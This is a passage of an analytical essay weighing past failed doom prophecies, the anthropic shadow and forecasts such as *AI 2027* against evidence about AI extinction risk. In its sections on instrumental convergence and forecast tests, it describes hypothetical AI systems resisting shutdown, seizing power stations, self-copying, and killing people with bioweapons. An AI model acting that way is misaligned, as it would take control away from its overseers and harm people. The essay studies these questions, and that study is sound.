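The anthropic shadow barely affects most of the failed predictions on Mueller's list, because the disasters would have left plenty of people to record them. If an event has a 50 percent chance of happening and humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving it, then by the formula from Ćirković and colleagues, the underlying chance of the event is only about 0.5 percent higher than the one survivors would infer. A third world war or a great famine would probably have been that kind of event. Pinker can therefore count these failures as evidence with almost no correction, although they are less relevant to extinction.

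Near misses help for a similar reason. A planet that was often hit by the largest asteroids would also have been hit by many smaller ones, which leave craters but don't kill everyone. A commenter on the Cold Button Issues post thought the anthropic shadow was a weak argument in the case of asteroids and supervolcanoes, because scientists know of few if any occasions when humanity nearly died out.

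The leading candidate for a near-extinction of humans is the eruption of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Ćirković and colleagues mention the idea that it cut the human population to about 1,000. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, are more doubtful. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most of the other great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time, though other species should have suffered badly if our ancestors had survived only by extraordinary luck.

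A few dangers would leave no near misses to find. Some physicists have speculated that empty space could collapse into a different state in a bubble that expands at the speed of light. Tegmark and Bostrom note that nobody could see such a bubble coming or study the places it had destroyed. A record with no sign of disaster is weaker evidence about this kind of danger than about asteroids, because the survivors' only evidence is that they survived.

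### The bound on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use humanity's long survival to set an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including unknown ones. If a species faces a constant annual risk μ, its chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. With an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so they consider it nearly certain that the risk is lower. With an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 10 percent, so the risk is probably lower than that too. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the annual risk that gives a 10 percent chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000.

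Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also check whether the shadow could have biased these figures. If producing scientists takes long enough, any scientist will look back on a long past, even in a dangerous world. They find that even if science arises through a rare chance event, the limits change by less than a factor of two. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few species that produced scientists would have done so unusually early, and their scientists would look back on a short past. The record becomes uninformative only if science takes nearly 200,000 years to develop and almost never arises sooner. They think this implausible, partly because some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before the practice became widespread. Thomas argues that they didn't need the correction at all, and that using all the evidence produces their original figures.

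The fossil record is consistent with the limits based on *Homo sapiens*, 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 87,000 a year. The highest cited estimate for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is about 1 in 560,000 a year, far below both. It is somewhat above the limit for the genus, 1 in 870,000, so other mammals provide less support for that tighter limit.

Estimates of extinction risk based on how long humans have survived leave out man-made risks, because the method works only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Nobody had nuclear weapons until 1945, so we can't estimate the risk they pose from the fact that humans survived the ice ages.

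### Has technology made us safer?

Pinker draws a more cheerful conclusion about the present. Our ancestors could do nothing about asteroids and supervolcanoes, but people can now track asteroids and could push a dangerous one off course, and NASA has worked out a way to cool the magma under a supervolcano. In that sense, he writes, technology has made this era "a uniquely safe one." He also thinks it is a mistake to call ours the first civilization that can destroy itself, because most past civilizations perished, often for want of better farming, medicine or weapons. (Their neighbors usually survived, though, which is why there is a historical record of them.)

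Pinker is right about asteroids, but there was very little natural risk to remove. A 1 in 870,000 chance of natural extinction each year comes to about 1 in 8,700 per century. Even if technology removed all of that risk, a new danger with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone this century would add 87 times as much risk as technology had removed.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that new dangers have already raised the risk of extinction above its natural level. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the researchers' most cautious upper limit on the yearly natural risk. Kennedy was guessing and the one in a thousand is an assumption, but the natural risk is so low that even a rough estimate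 of the risk from nuclear war can be well above it.

The record since 1945 is too short to settle the matter. The calculation that puts an upper bound of 1 in 87,000 on the annual risk of extinction from natural causes gives a bound of only about 1 in 35 when applied to 81 years of survival. The years before anyone built a potentially dangerous AI also provide no evidence about whether such an AI would be deadly, because humanity was equally likely to survive them either way.

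### Does a new danger mean a high risk?

Particle colliders are a good example of a new technology with a tiny risk. Physicists once worried that the collisions might set off the collapse of empty space or create something that would swallow the Earth. But cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, at least a thousand times as often as colliders do, according to a safety report that Tegmark and Bostrom cite. To avoid relying on Earth's own survival, they look at when it formed. If space were prone to such catastrophes, most observers would live on planets that formed early, and Earth formed rather late. They conclude that natural catastrophes of this sort happen at most about once in a billion years, which limits the annual risk from colliders to one in a trillion. (Thomas thinks that plain survival would have given an even tighter limit.)

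Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, uses the anthropic shadow to argue that new human activities may be more dangerous than they look. He thinks a catastrophe that would wipe out life on Earth may well be long overdue, and that even minor human actions, such as those that warm the climate, could trigger it. Without the shadow, though, there is no reason to think the Earth is so fragile.

To cause human extinction, a threat has to kill nearly everyone. *Extinction of the human species* points out that people live in a wide range of environments, can learn about a threat and respond to it, and could start again from a small number of survivors. Most new technologies are far from capable of killing that many people. AI has no natural equivalent comparable to the cosmic rays, and the relevance of its closest natural parallel, the arrival of a more capable species, is disputed. Because AI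 is new, humanity's long survival is not evidence about the risk from AI, but novelty doesn't make AI dangerous. Any estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction has to come from evidence about AI itself.

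## How should past errors be weighed against specific evidence about AI?

If the record of failed predictions leaves you with a low credence in extinction by AI, how far should you change your mind when someone gives you a detailed argument that AI is dangerous?

Some people think specific evidence about AI should hardly change an estimate based on past errors, because plausible arguments for doom have always been available. Recht mentions *The Population Bomb*, in which Paul Ehrlich predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. Readers who believed him were misled. On this view, the record of failed predictions should limit how strongly people believe a new one, however good the argument for it looks.

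Others use the record of failed predictions to set a starting probability, which evidence about AI can raise or lower. Suppose researchers find something ten times as likely to turn up if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. Someone who started at 4.5 percent, the figure Laplace's rule gives after 20 failed warnings, should go up to about 32 percent, while someone who started at 0.1 percent should go up to only about 1 percent. A low starting probability still matters a lot, but more evidence of the same kind could overcome it.

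A 1 percent ceiling on credence in AI doom can't be right if people mean it literally, because they would have to keep to it even while watching an AI system take over power stations. The sensible idea behind it is the bias version of Pinker's argument, that one more persuasive essay about doom should hardly change anyone's mind. Past failed predictions are a good reason to discount such essays, but a poor reason to discount a test of whether AI models resist being shut down, because the test can come out either way.

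### The exchange of autumn 2026

On September 20, 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker declined in his open letter of September 26. He thinks debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport, and he suggested that bets should instead be about verifiable predictions. He apologized for any offense but kept his low opinion of the doom scenarios, including the one in which an AI built to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

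Alexander (2026) replied to Pinker on October 6 in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quoting the first argument on Pinker's list. Pinker objects that people who fear AI treat intelligence as an amount of power and extrapolate it from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

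Alexander says he needs only the everyday claim that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3. If each generation of models is smarter than the last, one will eventually pass us. He accepts that progress will level off at some point, but sees no reason for that to happen just below human level. He adds that psychologists have found a general factor of ability in humans and a similar one in rats and primates, and that the AI models that are best at translation are also best at sonnets and political forecasts. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence can't be compared across systems, but a weaker one to the point about experiments, since cells take time to grow however smart the biologist is.

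Pinker returned to the subject on November 23 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which begins with a scenario of AI doom that Alexander co-wrote and recalls that *Enlightenment Now* was skeptical of such scenarios. The subtitle lists its subjects as "Intelligence, consciousness, altruism, rationality," and the difference between AI safety and AI doom. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker's description of Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points" and gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism.

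Neither of Pinker's pieces leads with the long history of failed prophecies. He puts his claims about intelligence up front.

### Does a dangerous AI need to want power?

Pinker's other main argument is that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a 2022 discussion, quotes him mocking the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination." The phrase "alpha-male" suggests that he sees this lust as a primate trait.

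The commenters reply that Pinker has missed instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different goals will find many of the same sub-goals useful, such as acquiring resources and avoiding interference. Even if it doesn't care about power, an AI whose only goal is to finish a job has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't finish the job once it is off.

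Pinker is right that an intelligent system need not want power. But intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness either, so his argument leaves open what an AI would want, which depends on how people build and train it. Instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with many different goals would seek power as a means to them, is a theoretical argument. Anyone impressed by the record of failed predictions will want to see AI systems behave that way before giving it much weight.

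### Who has been wrong about AI?

Alexander also accuses Pinker of having a bad record himself. He says Pinker began doubting in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much smarter, and has repeated the mistake since. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 couldn't reliably say how many trophies were on a table after somebody added one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who debated Pinker, recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker's side was "more impressed by GPT-3's blunders" than by its abilities. Alexander predicted that later models would solve the trophy problem, and says Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 could solve it, and Alexander adds that an internal OpenAI model has since solved Navier-Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

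According to Alexander, Pinker said of AI in 2023, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a related measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Steady doubling is exponential growth, so on this measure Pinker was wrong.

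Pinker's view that a mechanism is good at some problems and bad at others has held up better. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Many others shared Pinker's mistake of underestimating AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* cites a 2025 follow-up to a forecasting tournament, which found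 that superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent chance to benchmark results that AI went on to achieve. Superforecasters rely heavily on base rates, which work well for elections and wars but probably less well for a technology that is changing this fast.

Alexander's coffeepocalypse essay questioned track-record arguments, but he makes one himself here. His reference class is much better, because he judges one man's forecasts about AI by that man's earlier forecasts about AI and doesn't have to decide whether the Book of Revelation counts as a relevant prediction.

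Pinker's mistakes about what AI can do don't show that he is wrong about whether it will kill us. Someone who insisted in 1900 that airplanes would never fly was wrong, but that didn't mean airplanes would wipe out humanity. Pinker's errors count against his first argument, because he can no longer rely so much on AI staying weak. They hardly affect his argument about dominance, which would be just as good or bad if AI were ten times as capable.

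### The dates in *AI 2027*

Pinker's November essay opens with a passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He notes that *AI 2027* had called 2027 the most likely year, and that 2027 was about six weeks away. The forecast brings to mind preachers who named a date for the end of the world and then had to explain why it hadn't come.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave 2027 as the most likely year for somebody to build AGI, not for the world to end. AGI here means AI that can match humans across most kinds of thinking. Their median estimates were somewhat later, as Pinker acknowledges. In the passage he quotes, the killing takes place in mid-2030, and the scenario also has a second, more hopeful ending. Everyone being alive at the end of 2027 would therefore not be evidence against a massacre set for 2030.

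Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the pace they predicted on the measures they could quantify, and they later raised this figure to about 75 percent. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029.

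Since then their forecasts have moved earlier. In spring 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, they now all think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029.

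The forecast changed mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, that anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't be surprising, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model had given that much AI-driven acceleration by November less than a 4 percent chance. But outsiders can't check METR's estimates, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

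The dates in failed prophecies usually keep moving later, but so far in 2026 the date in this forecast has moved earlier. The forecast also comes with reasons and a deadline that anyone can check, which is better practice than that of most of the prophets Pinker cites. It is still a forecast about what AI will be able to do, and it takes further argument to show that a superhuman AI researcher would lead to everyone's death.

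### Why do careful forecasters disagree?

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, investigated why some careful people consider AI doom very unlikely and others don't. The study brought together eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in the effective altruism community recommended the worried experts. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, argued and looked for "cruxes," questions to be answered mostly by 2030 that would change their minds about an existential catastrophe by 2100.

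| | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI does severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The forecasts barely converged, and not all of the change came from the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

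Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, yet their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A skeptic can therefore accept everything Alexander says about GPT-6 and still put the risk far below 1 percent.

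Different base rates explain part of the gap between the two groups. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction look unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Eight weeks of discussion didn't settle this long-standing dispute over which reference class to use.

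The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics generally wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. One of the questions most likely to narrow the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2.

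The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. The more informative result is that the gap narrowed only slightly after extensive argument. The study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

The institute's newer forecasts fall between the two groups. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a panel of experts put the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe at 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. Four leading AI models gave median forecasts of 6 percent and 12.3 percent on a similar question. A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies, so the chance of extinction should be lower. Another of the institute's tests suggests that the best AI models now forecast about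 as well as superforecasters. However, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that nobody yet knows how far this skill carries over to less ordinary questions, and the question of extinction is highly unusual.

### Can survival embarrass a 10 percent forecast?

Mueller complains that people who give AI a 10 percent chance of killing everyone have made themselves safe from embarrassment. He is mostly right about a single forecast. Suppose you think it equally likely that the right number is 10 percent or 0.1 percent, and then the decade passes and everyone is still alive. Your credence in the 10 percent forecast should now be

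0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999) = 0.47

If we think a forecaster who gave doom a 10 percent chance is as likely to be right as one who gave it a 0.1 percent chance, and doom doesn't happen, the probability that the first forecaster was right falls only from 50 percent to about 47 percent. If the first forecaster had said 90 percent, it would fall to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.999), or about 9 percent. Survival is therefore strong evidence against a forecaster only if they thought doom was very likely.

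It matters how confident the people who made the failed predictions were. Of those Mueller quotes, Wells, Grew and Morgenthau made their predictions without qualification, but the British prime minister was sure only about what would happen if another war came, and Toynbee gave no date. Mueller also quotes *The Fate of the Earth*, a 1982 bestseller that said people would soon have to choose between extinction and getting rid of nuclear weapons. None of them gave a numerical probability. Their failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who says that AI will certainly kill us, but a much weaker reason to distrust someone who says it might.

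Most of the AI researchers in the news say AI might cause a catastrophe. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who sees "maybe 20%" odds that within a year AI will have left you dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number when the question gets too complicated. But even a made-up number can be scored if it has a deadline. Suppose you have equal credence in two forecasters, one who gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophe in each of the next five years and one who gives 0.1 percent. If nothing happens in those five years, your credence in the first should fall from 50 percent to about 25 percent.

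People who predict an AI catastrophe often also predict earlier events, which can be used to test their forecasts before any catastrophe. Say one forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, and a rival gives 10 percent. If you start with 50 percent credence in each forecaster, your credence in the first should fall to 25 percent if it doesn't arrive and rise to about 88 percent if it does. Either way, you would learn far more in a year than you would from a decade of human survival.

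Valentine (2025) proposed a looser test in the LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028*. If the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025, people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He compares talk about AI to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. This is a good test of the mood, but he admits that he can't precisely define "basically like it does today", so people who want to stay worried can easily say that the situation has changed.

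All of these tests have the same limit as the arguments of Pinker's critics, because a forecaster can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about how dangerous it is. Testing the danger requires looking at how AI systems behave when they could gain power or avoid being shut down. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study ranked demonstrations of harmful power-seeking among the things most likely to change their minds. Most of the study's questions will have answers by 2030.
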